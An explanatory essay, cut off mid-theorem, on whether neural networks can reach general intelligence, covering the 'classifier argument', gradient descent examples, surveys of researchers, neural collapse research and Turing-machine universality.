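# Are neural networks a route to general intelligence, or is general intelligence a software problem?

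## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a computer system that can learn and do the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Today's leading AI systems, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote out, as in older programs. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether such networks could ever amount to general intelligence, and two claims keep coming up.

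The first claim, the classifier argument, is that a neural network only sorts its inputs into clusters formed during training, and that nothing which only sorts can be generally intelligent. The second, the know-how claim, is that AGI doesn't exist because nobody knows the right algorithm. On this view, existing computers could run that algorithm, so bigger networks and more hardware don't address the problem.

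Critics of present-day AI often hold both claims at once. For example, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), a preprint from a physics department in Hanoi, argues that AGI cannot come from current neural networks "regardless of scale". It also argues that predictions of AGI keep failing because researchers misunderstand the structure of intelligence, not because they lack compute (the amount of calculation available). But the classifier argument is about what one type of program can do, while the know-how claim is about what people have yet to find out, so evidence for one may not support the other.

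### How a network computes and how it learns

*Deep neural networks* (Smith, 2016), a position paper for a workshop on whether such networks could be the basis of AGI, gives the standard description of a unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a non-linear "squashing" function. Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

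Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of pixels or numbers that stand for words, and the last gives the answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. An input's representation is the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for it. Inputs whose representations lie close together form a cluster, and the classifier argument takes its name from these clusters.

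Training sets the weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. Take the smallest possible network: one unit, one weight *w*, no squashing function. It multiplies its input by *w*. The training data consist of a single example, in which the input is 2 and the right output is 3. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5. The output is then 1, which is 2 too low, and the error, measured as the square of the difference, is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error as the weight changes:

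slope = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope by a small fraction of it, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05:

new *w* = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The output is now 1.8 and the error is 1.44. A second step raises the weight to 1.14 and lowers the error to about 0.52. Each step moves the weight 40% of the remaining distance to 1.5, where the output is exactly 3.

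Large networks repeat this with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight in one sweep, working backwards through the layers from the error at the output. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of 1.61 and a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69.

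None of this worked well for deep networks at first. According to Smith, this was because the slope of the error was almost zero over large regions, so the weights barely moved, and because the computers of the 1990s were slow. Later designs changed the layout of the layers and the squashing function, and computers got faster.

### What might be lacking

When a network fails, the fault can lie in several places, and the one-weight network is small enough to show each of them.

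A network can fail because of its *architecture*, the fixed layout of the network. Suppose a network only multiplies its input by a number *w*, and the right outputs are the squares of the inputs: 1 for 1, 4 for 2, 9 for 3. No value of *w* gets all three right. The value with the smallest total squared error is about 2.57, and longer training will not improve on it.

It can lie in the *learning algorithm*, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the system. In the earlier example with input 2 and output 3, the architecture can produce the right answer with a weight of 1.5. But if the learning rate is raised to 0.3, the algorithm never reaches that weight. The weight jumps from 0.5 to 2.9, then to −0.46, and lands further from 1.5 with every step.

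There may be too little *data* to identify the rule. A single example with input 2 and output 3 fits both "multiply by 1.5" and "add 1". Those rules give 15 and 11 for an input of 10, and no learning algorithm can determine from this example alone which rule the teacher meant.

Training can also have too little *compute*. In the example, stopping after one step would leave the weight at 0.9. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so a network with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

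The other four produce the *weights*, which nobody sets by hand. Developers normally freeze the weights when training ends, so a language model in use can draw on the text in its context but does not keep what it learned there.

"Scaling" means adding weights, data and compute while keeping the architecture and the learning algorithm roughly the same. It can fix a shortage of data or compute, but not a badly chosen training setting, such as a learning rate of 0.3. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, divides sceptics of scaling into those who think the architecture of language models can never represent the world as people do and those who suspect the problem is how developers train them.

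### Three meanings of general intelligence

What counts as success is also in dispute, and the choice of definition can settle the verdict before any evidence comes in.

Some definitions of general intelligence are based on the work a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The report notes that OpenAI's charter uses a similar framing. This definition is appealing because it is measurable. Under it, how a system acquired its abilities and how much training it needed do not matter.

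A second family of definitions is based on learning. François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills from limited experience. Bui's collection of definitions includes a simpler one from Peter Voss, "the ability to learn anything". Transformer's article gives an example of how learning efficiency can differ from performance. Its author qualified for a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, whereas the robotaxi company Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat favours the human, since a teenager has already spent about sixteen years seeing and moving before the first lesson, but the gap is still very large.

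The third definition comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who considers the ability to create new explanations the mark of general intelligence. Under this definition, how well a system does known jobs or how quickly it learns known skills is irrelevant.

A system could do most paid desk work, yet have learned it from more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes and need another huge training run for every new trade. It would be close to AGI if the measure is work, but would do badly if the measure is learning, and it might have made no progress at all by Deutsch's measure. A bright ten-year-old is hopeless at most paid work, but is very good at learning and constantly makes up explanations. The strength of the classifier argument therefore depends on the measure. Sorting, if it is fine-grained enough, might well cover most paid work, but it is much harder to see how it could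 produce an explanation that nobody has thought of before.

Even small differences in wording affect the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines.

### Turing's machine and the quarrel over symbols

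Both claims have precursors in Alan Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and then asked what it would take to build a machine that did well. He guessed that about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would be enough, and expected engineers to supply it. He wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming," which is the earliest well-known form of the know-how claim.

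Turing estimated that sixty people, each working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, could finish the program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain starts with rather little mechanism and a lot of blank space. The paper that called machine intelligence a programming problem thus proposed to solve it with a machine that learns. Turing saw no conflict between the two, and there is none, because a learning algorithm is also software. It is still unclear how much of the machine's intelligence would come from the initial program and how much from its education.

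The field then split over this point. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a brain-inspired program that adjusts the strength of its connections with experience, and the New York Times expected it one day to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself". By the 1970s most researchers had switched to writing rules by hand. Transformer's article describes a typical product, a diagnostic program that researchers built by interviewing doctors about bacterial infections and turning their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out anything the doctors could not put into words.

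This rule-based tradition is called symbolic AI. In the Noema essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes how Rosenblatt and, in the 1980s, David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland offered networks as a replacement for symbols. When deep networks became practical in the early 2010s, their pioneers hoped to eliminate symbols entirely.

In a short 2019 essay called "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), concluded that general methods which exploit computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". AI100 (2021), a report from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, quotes this conclusion along with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply that every notable success had needed "substantial amounts of human ingenuity". The two claims are partly compatible,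 because people have to invent the general methods that make good use of computation.

### Why either claim could be true alone

Even if the classifier argument is right and networks are a dead end, we might lack compute rather than know-how. The only methods that work might be ones we already know but that need too much computation to run. Exhaustive program search, for instance, tries every possible program, shortest first, until one fits the examples. The algorithm is easy to write down, but there are about 10⁶⁰ programs of 200 binary digits, and no computer will ever get through them.

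If the know-how claim is right instead, networks might still be the correct material. In the one-weight network with a learning rate of 0.3, for example, a good weight exists and the machine is fast enough, and only the procedure for finding the weight fails. Similarly, someone could hold that a present-day network with the right weights would be generally intelligent, but that nobody has yet discovered how to train one.

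Both claims could also be false, in which case networks suffice and the remaining need is for more compute and data.

If the know-how claim is right, a new method could be scaled up quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this argument to people who expect a new approach to take decades. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the release of ChatGPT. Most of that time went into scaling up, which has now been done. If someone found a new method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to invest in it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang. The argument assumes that the new method would run well on the chips laboratories already have, which is likely for a relative of today's networks and much less certain for anything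 else.

### Who holds what

| Position | Associated with | What is lacking | Classifier argument | Know-how claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Mainly compute and data | Reject | Mostly reject |
| Networks that learn differently | Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Steven Byrnes | A better learning algorithm; for LeCun a new architecture too | Reject | Accept that the method is missing; differ on compute |
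| Hybrids | Gary Marcus | Symbolic programs joined to networks | Accept for networks alone | Accept that ideas are missing |
| New theory first | David Deutsch | An account of how minds create explanations | Accept for present systems | Accept |
| AGI is impossible | Roger Penrose; John Searle, with a qualification | Something no program can supply | Accept the conclusion on other grounds | Reject |

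*Position* (2026), which favors systems of AI agents over single large models, quotes a confident statement of the case for scaling. In that 2022 DeepMind paper, Reed and colleagues say that one can obtain an agent capable of many tasks, and quick to learn more, "by scaling data, compute and parameters" (parameters are mostly weights). *Position* accepts that scaling works but expects a bottleneck because each further gain takes more resources than the last. Measured curves do show shrinking returns, but this doesn't establish that the gains will stop. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, on systems that "start to point to AGI", and Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on a date as early as 2026. It adds that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. The large laboratories also revise their training methods as they grow their models, so scaling is harder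 to separate from changes in how models learn than a table can show.

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes all doubt that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI, but none of them has given up on neural networks, so their views don't support the classifier argument. LeCun wants networks that predict abstract states of the world, Sutton wants systems that learn from their own experience, and Byrnes thinks the brain runs a learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

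In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Sutton says that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element to a neural network is "probably a mistake", and the article reports LeCun's view that symbolic methods are "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Hybrid systems have nonetheless had some success. The chess program Stockfish pairs a network with a symbolic tree of moves. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher trained at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. By her account, a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needed a tenth as many and reached 92% with a hundredth. But the scenes contained things like red balls and green cubes, for which a person can specify the relevant relations in advance. Common sense has been harder to specify. The Cyc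 project has been writing it down as logical statements since 1984 and now has more than 25 million of them. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks the project was "almost surely a bad idea".

Bui names Searle and Penrose among the opponents of the view that computation can produce intelligence. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do, which would rule out every program, including neural networks. Searle, a philosopher, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He did not deny that a machine might behave as if it understood, so he counts among those who think AGI is impossible only if general intelligence requires actual understanding.

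### What researchers say when asked

The most often quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The society surveyed its community for AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, and received 475 responses. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

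Two thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and only 19% worked in corporate research. Companies build the largest models, and their staff see the newest results but also have the most to gain from optimism. Respondents also chose which themes to answer. Just over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on robots and other embodied systems. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the AGI questions presumably had views on AGI.

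The bigger difficulty is interpreting the answer. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and it referred to the approaches of early 2025. LeCun, Marcus, Deutsch and Penrose could all tick "very unlikely" despite their different views. The result counts against scaling as a sufficient plan, but it doesn't particularly support the classifier argument or show whether today's computers would be enough for a better algorithm.

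A separate AAAI question addresses the case for hybrids more directly. Respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% said at least half. If everyone who took the reasoning theme answered, that is about 160 people. Scientific American describes the survey more sweepingly, as showing that a large majority rejects the idea that neural networks alone will match human intelligence.

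Two other surveys asked related questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI papers and found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The researchers did not define AGI, and they collected the answers in June and July 2024, so the survey is no more recent than the AAAI's despite its date. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can think that AGI is inevitable and that scaling is the wrong way to get there. CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, asked 350 experts who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 46% expected a few actors while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. CFR thinks this split probably reflects disagreement over whether scaling will continue to produce gains, but it might equally reflect different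 guesses about export controls, theft or the free release of models.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a recent posting of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013, just as deep learning was taking off. They asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and let them choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, followed by faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. Together, these three produced most of the following decade's progress. Methods that were still completely unknown drew 32.5%.

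## What it means to say that a network classifies over learned clusters

The last layer of most networks sorts representations into classes, and in some networks it does so by picking the nearest cluster. The classifier argument starts from this fact, but it depends on the earlier layers, which are harder to describe in this way.

### How the last layer picks a class

Suppose a network has to label photographs as cats or dogs. The earlier layers turn each photograph into a representation *x*, and the last layer gives each class a score:

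score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *w* · *x* is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, with one weight in *w* for each, and *b* is a fixed positive or negative number added to the class's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Let the representation have only two numbers, with cats clustered around (0, 0) and dogs around (4, 0). A new photograph lands at (3, 1). Its squared distance from the cat centre is 3² + 1² = 10, and from the dog centre 1² + 1² = 2, so the nearest centre is the dog one. The last layer can reach the same answer without measuring any distances. It only needs each class's *w* to equal the class centre and each *b* to equal minus half the centre's squared length:

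cat score = 0 × 3 + 0 × 1 − 0 = 0

dog score = 4 × 3 + 0 × 1 − 8 = 4

probability of dog = e⁴ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁴) = 54.6 ÷ 55.6 ≈ 0.98

The scores differ by 4, which is half the difference between the squared distances (8). Weights chosen this way produce the same ratio for any input, so the nearest centre always gets the highest score.

With other weights, the layer still compares distances to a set of centres, but with a fixed adjustment that favours some centres over others. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) prove this in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* for any rule that picks the highest of several scores of this form. The centres depend only on the weights, though, and the proof doesn't show that they lie in the middle of clusters of training examples.

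### Neural collapse

Training often does put them there. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three well-known image network designs on seven standard sets of labelled images, and continued long after the networks had labelled practically every training image correctly. The weights keep changing at that stage because the error still shrinks as the probability given to the right label approaches 1.

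In what Papyan and colleagues call neural collapse, the representations of all the training images in a class drew together until they almost coincided. The class centres spread out until they were equally far from their common average and at equal angles to one another, so three classes would sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The last layer's weights lined up with the centres, and the network in effect chose the class with the nearest centre. In its final step, a network in this state literally classifies over learned clusters.

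Neural collapse describes how the network handles its training images, however. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements with new images and found that the representations of those images did not collapse. They also found cases in which more collapse made the representations worse for a different task. This is expected, because a representation reduced to a class label has lost details that another task might need. Hui and colleagues also point out that two networks can make identical decisions when only one has collapsed. Collapse is therefore weak evidence about how a network arrives at its answers.

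### Flat-sided regions

The earlier layers divide up their inputs too. Many networks use a squashing function called the ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU unit therefore divides its input space in two along a flat boundary, outputting zero on one side and a weighted sum on the other. Together, the boundaries from a layer of these units divide the space into many flat-sided regions.

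Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, showed that within each region of the input space, every output of the network is a single weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. They connected this division of space to K-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres. This is probably the best mathematical support for the idea that networks sort their inputs at every stage.

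A very small network shows how these regions differ from classes. Its inputs are the settings of two switches, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and its output indicates whether they differ. One hidden unit applies the ReLU to *a* − *b*, another applies it to *b* − *a*, and the output is their sum. The line *a* = *b* separates the region where *a* is larger and the output is *a* − *b* from the region where *b* is larger and the output is *b* − *a*.

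The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the output 1, although they lie in different regions. The input (0.9, 0.2) lies in the same region as (1, 0) but gives 0.7. The region determines which formula the network applies, and the output also depends on where in the region the input lies.

A network also doesn't learn its regions one at a time. A layer of 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Balestriero and Baraniuk note that many of these may be empty, but if even a tiny fraction exist, most of them contain no training example. Balestriero and colleagues prove that changing a single unit alters many regions at once, and that in general training cannot adjust one region without affecting others. A network's behavior in a region with no training examples is a side effect of what it learned elsewhere. That behavior could be a sensible extension of the pattern or nonsense,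 and we can't tell which from the geometry alone.

Balestriero and Baraniuk also interpret each region's weighted sum as a template that the network compares with the image. They trained one network to rely on template matching alone, and it labelled 76.0% of new images correctly on a ten-class test, compared with 80.6% for the best version they tried. The template changes from region to region, so the network computes one to suit each image, which makes this method more flexible than comparing images with a fixed set of stored pictures.

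All this is exact for ReLU networks. Most language models are transformers, which use smoother functions, and Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, treat the division into regions as an approximation for them. They also warn that a cluster found in a hidden layer may have no effect on the output, because a later layer can merge two clusters completely, for example by multiplying the difference between them by zero.

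### Predicting the next word is classification

A language model is a classifier even when it writes essays or computer programs, because each time it predicts a token, it treats every token in the vocabulary as a class. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3.1. The last layer scores these tokens the same way it scored cats and dogs. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and classifies the longer text. Applying a rule repeatedly to its own output may compute things that applying it once cannot.

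Perfect neural collapse fits language badly, however, because it requires a small number of equally common classes, one correct label for each input and very long training. Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by other language models. The collection contains 29,233 different tokens, but the trained models' representations had at most 1,024 numbers, too few to hold that many class centres at equal angles. Some tokens are also far more common than others. More than half the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma comes next in only about three quarters of those, so the opening has no single correct next token, however long the training.

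Even so, Wu and Papyan found that several signs of collapse grew stronger with larger models and longer training, and that these signs correlated with better predictions on new text. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) reaches a different conclusion after studying 14 openly available models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Abrahao grouped tokens into broad categories and found that, excluding one atypical model, differences between categories made up 4–12% of the variation among representations. Differences between tokens in the same category made up another 4–13%, and the remaining 79–91% was variation among different contexts that lead to the same next token.

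The openings "She paid the money into the" and "He moored the boat to the" might both continue with "bank", which would put them in the same class, but a model needs to keep them apart if the rest of the text is to make sense. On Abrahao's figures, we would learn rather little about a representation from the next token. Abrahao regards the rest of the representation as stored information about context, which the network is not trained to remove.

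The direct evidence for that reading is narrower than the 79–91% figure suggests. The spread between tokens within a category grew with how much the context matters in choosing between them, but total variation showed no such link, so some of the 79–91% could be of no use to the model. Abrahao also found no consistent trend with model size, contrary to Wu and Papyan. One possible reason is how collapse was measured. Abrahao reports that a particular measure produced a large but spurious size trend in an earlier version of the work, and Wu and Papyan appear to have used the same one. The models also differ, since Wu and Papyan's were trained on the same children's stories up to ten times.

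### What the clusters leave out

In the 2008 essay "The Cluster Structure of Thingspace", the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a space with a dimension for every property a thing can have, where each thing is a point. Birds form a cluster in this space because feathers, wings and egg-laying tend to occur together. The word "bird" refers to this cluster rather than to a list of conditions that every bird must meet. A robin lies near the middle of the cluster and a penguin near the edge. If human concepts work this way, then sorting things into clusters is part of general intelligence, and a machine's doing so is not evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

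But the dimensions of Yudkowsky's space are supplied in advance, whereas the useful clusters usually don't exist yet in a network's raw inputs. In the switch example, the "same" inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the "different" inputs are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes have their centre at (0.5, 0.5), so a nearest-centre rule on the raw inputs can't tell them apart. After the hidden layer has done its subtractions and the results are added up, every "same" input is at 0 and every "different" input is at 1. This is perfect collapse, and it makes the last step trivial. The network does classify over clusters, but the subtractions solved the problem by creating those clusters.

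The number that the switch network computes is also graded. It is 0.1 for settings that nearly match and 0.9 for settings that are far apart, and a label of "same" or "different" discards this detail. Larger networks keep such information too, at least for a time. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on a toy language whose inputs described a colour and a shape. Each of the eight combinations had its own label, so the labels made a red circle no more like a red square than like a blue star. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape still had more similar representations. With enough training, the larger models lost most of this similarity and moved towards neural collapse, in which the classes are equally spaced.

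That result partly supports both sides. The networks learned similarities that nobody had labelled, then mostly lost them, at least in the final layer, because the task didn't require them. Practical language models stop training long before this stage.

Representations can also encode relations as directions. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the representations their network had learned for words, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Knowing that "king" and "queen" both belong to a cluster for royalty would not tell us this. The usual test adds the step from "man" to "woman" to "king" and looks for the nearest word, but it makes the effect look stronger than it is because it excludes those three words from the possible answers.

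Finally, many networks don't classify. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild 2026), a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning, describes one example, the diffusion models that generate images. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to predict the noise, which is a long list of continuous numbers with no classes. The networks in game-playing programs output a single continuous number that estimates how promising a position is. Statisticians call such tasks regression. A critic can widen the claim to cover them by saying that a network's output always lies on a curve fitted to examples, which is roughly how the best-known critics put it.

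### The classifier argument and its authors

Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

1. A network's output is a classification, or a point on a curve that training has fitted to examples.
2. A network therefore does nothing except match new inputs to patterns formed in training.
3. Matching of this kind works only for inputs close to the training examples.
4. General intelligence requires coping with situations unlike any met before.
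5. So such a network cannot be generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if premises 2, 3 and 4 are true. Few critics defend exactly this version, but Chollet comes close. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of Keras, his software library for building networks, he describes a network as a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations. He compares its work to uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. He argues that the resulting mapping is reliable only where training examples are densely packed, and calls this "local generalization". He says people are capable of "extreme generalization" because they can reason about situations they have never experienced.

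His main example is a moon landing. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, while people can work them out from physics and succeed within a few attempts. The difference is real, but the comparison leaves out the centuries of observation and failed theories it took to develop the physics.

Continuity is too weak a constraint to support the argument, because the switch network is a continuous mapping and still computes an exact logical rule for every setting of the switches. Chollet also argues that even where a suitable network exists, training may fail to find it. This is a claim about what training does in practice, and it doesn't follow from the geometry. In 2017 he predicted that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product manager's description into working code, but language models now do this routinely. He could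 reply that most software resembles software already in the training data, but he had given programming as an example of something that requires reasoning.

In a later edition of his textbook, Deep Learning with Python, Chollet says he has seen no progress on these problems since 2017, although models have grown by four or five orders of magnitude. The book describes a language model as a static database that can blend its stored items. One of its examples is an early ChatGPT answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, an error that arose because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. Developers later fixed that answer, but Chollet regards such fixes as patches that leave the underlying fault in place.

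Gary Marcus made a broader case in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He described deep learning, as people mainly used it then, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. He listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to changed problems and its difficulty with hierarchical structure such as the grammar of a sentence. He advocated hybrid systems, so he did not conclude that researchers should abandon networks, and in 2025 he argued that language models that run computer code had vindicated him. His argument has less force against a system that combines a network with other tools.

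Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, said in a 2018 interview that deep learning's achievements amount to "just curve fitting". His objection is about causes. A falling barometer comes before a storm, so a curve fitted to weather records can predict storms from barometer readings. But the same records are equally consistent with the barometer causing the storm, and only an experiment or prior knowledge can rule this out. This limit comes from the data, so it would apply to any program that only observes, including a symbolic one, but not to a network that can act and observe what happens. In 2023 Pearl acknowledged that his results on these limits did not account for language models, whose training text already contains causal claims written by people.

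More recent critics reach the same conclusion with different arguments. In *The AI Race*, Sublime examines three families of current systems and concludes that deep networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. He adds that the danger comes from how people use and regulate today's models, not from AGI.

### Must learning by association be shallow?

Premise 2 is appealing partly because of how networks learn. The small corrections of gradient descent resemble what psychologists call learning by association, as when Pavlov's dogs came to connect a bell with food. It seems natural to conclude that gradient descent can only produce associations, and that reasoning must come from somewhere else. The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" for thinking neural networks could not explain structured thinking.

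Rothschild replies that a simple learning method can produce something that isn't simple. His example is supervised learning, which means training with a target output for each input. Its obvious use is in narrow tasks such as sorting pictures into cats and non-cats, but researchers have found ways to put very different problems into the same form. For language, the target is the next word of an existing text. For chess, the only natural feedback is a win or a loss after dozens of moves, which doesn't show which moves were good. Researchers therefore train a network to estimate how promising each position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets for the earlier ones. The network can then guide play by favouring moves that lead to promising positions.

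Nobody could have been sure in advance that this would work. Rothschild notes that almost any problem can be described as supervised learning in some trivial sense, and that researchers discovered how many of these descriptions lead to systems that actually learn. Slow training by correction has now produced models that can work through a problem step by step within a single conversation, and Rothschild argues that what this training produces "is not itself associationist".

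Rothschild also limits the claim. Much of the success of deep networks depends on architectures that no theorist of association had imagined, such as networks that process every patch of an image in the same way. Deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with a lot of data, which fits Chollet's moon-landing example. Rothschild leaves open whether people learn as deep networks do.

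His evidence is mostly what the systems can do, and he is careful to call some of it "reasoning-like". A critic who believes that language models retrieve and blend stored solutions can accept every example in the paper. But the critic can no longer say that learning by association must be shallow, and would have to examine a particular network to find out whether it has learned anything deeper.

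### From "its output is a class" to "it only classifies"

That leaves the step from premise 1 to premise 2, which critics often treat as obvious. Consider a program that takes a whole number and answers "prime" or "not prime". Judged by its output, it is a classifier with two classes. It might look the number up in a long list of primes, or it might try dividing the number by smaller ones. Both versions give the same answer for every number on the list, so we can't tell from the form of the output which one we have. The chess program Stockfish also outputs one of the legal moves, which makes it a classifier of chess positions, but it chooses the move after searching through an enormous number of possible continuations.

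A student taking a multiple-choice exam sorts questions into A, B, C and D. Some students work out the answers, and others remember last year's paper. Chollet makes much the same comparison in his textbook, and proposes using a brand-new problem to tell them apart. This is a sensible test, but we have to run it, because we can't infer the result from the fact that a student ticks boxes.

In Chollet's later account, a language model does more than assign inputs to clusters. The textbook says that the model has collected millions of small text-processing programs during training, and that a prompt causes it to fetch one and run it. If a user asks for an explanation of list sorting in the style of a pirate, the model, on this account, retrieves a piece of knowledge about sorting and then applies a program that changes its style. Chollet still objects that the model cannot write a new program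 on its own when none of the stored ones fits, and that the stored ones often fail on unusual inputs.

It is just as easy to mistake a very large table of special cases for a general procedure, because both give the same answers to familiar questions. A network may have learned only the table even if its hidden layers could in principle hold the procedure. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 199 possible answers, and it may have memorised the sums or learned to carry the one. To find out which, researchers have to examine what its weights compute or test it on sums that no table formed in training could cover.

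## Whether a classifier used repeatedly can compute anything

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, that looks up one rule at a time in a table. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed list of states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. The table is therefore a classifier that assigns each combination to one of finitely many actions.

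### Adding 1 with three rules

This table adds 1 to a binary number. The head starts on the rightmost digit, in the state "carry".

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | left | done |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | done |

Given 1011 (eleven), the head reads a 1, writes 0 and moves left, which leaves 1010. It reads another 1 and writes another 0, which leaves 1000. Then it reads a 0, writes 1 and finishes with 1100 (twelve).

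The table is a tiny classifier that sorts three inputs into two actions, and using it once changes a single digit. The generality comes from the loop and the memory. The machine can add 1 to a binary number of any length because it keeps applying the table and the tape stores the results so far, though it needs a spare cell on the left to turn 1111 into 10000.

Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate every other one, given a description of that machine on its tape. Such a universal machine can be very small. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published one with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries. Under the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a universal machine can run any procedure that someone could write down as exact steps. Only being able to classify therefore doesn't limit what a system can compute, as long as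 it can loop and store results. But a laptop is also universal, and it would still need the right program to be generally intelligent.

### What one hidden layer can represent

The best-known theorem about the power of neural networks involves no loop. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem in 1989. A later version runs as follows. Let σ be any continuous squashing function that is not a polynomial (a sum of powers, such as *x*² + 3*x*). Let *f* be any continuous function from *n* numbers to *m* numbers on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let ε be any margin of error above zero. Then some network with one hidden layer,

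*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*A* · *x* + *b*),

differs from *f*(*x*) by less than ε for every *x* in that set. *A* and *C* contain the weights, and *b* contains the constants that the hidden units add. If σ is a polynomial, the guarantee fails.

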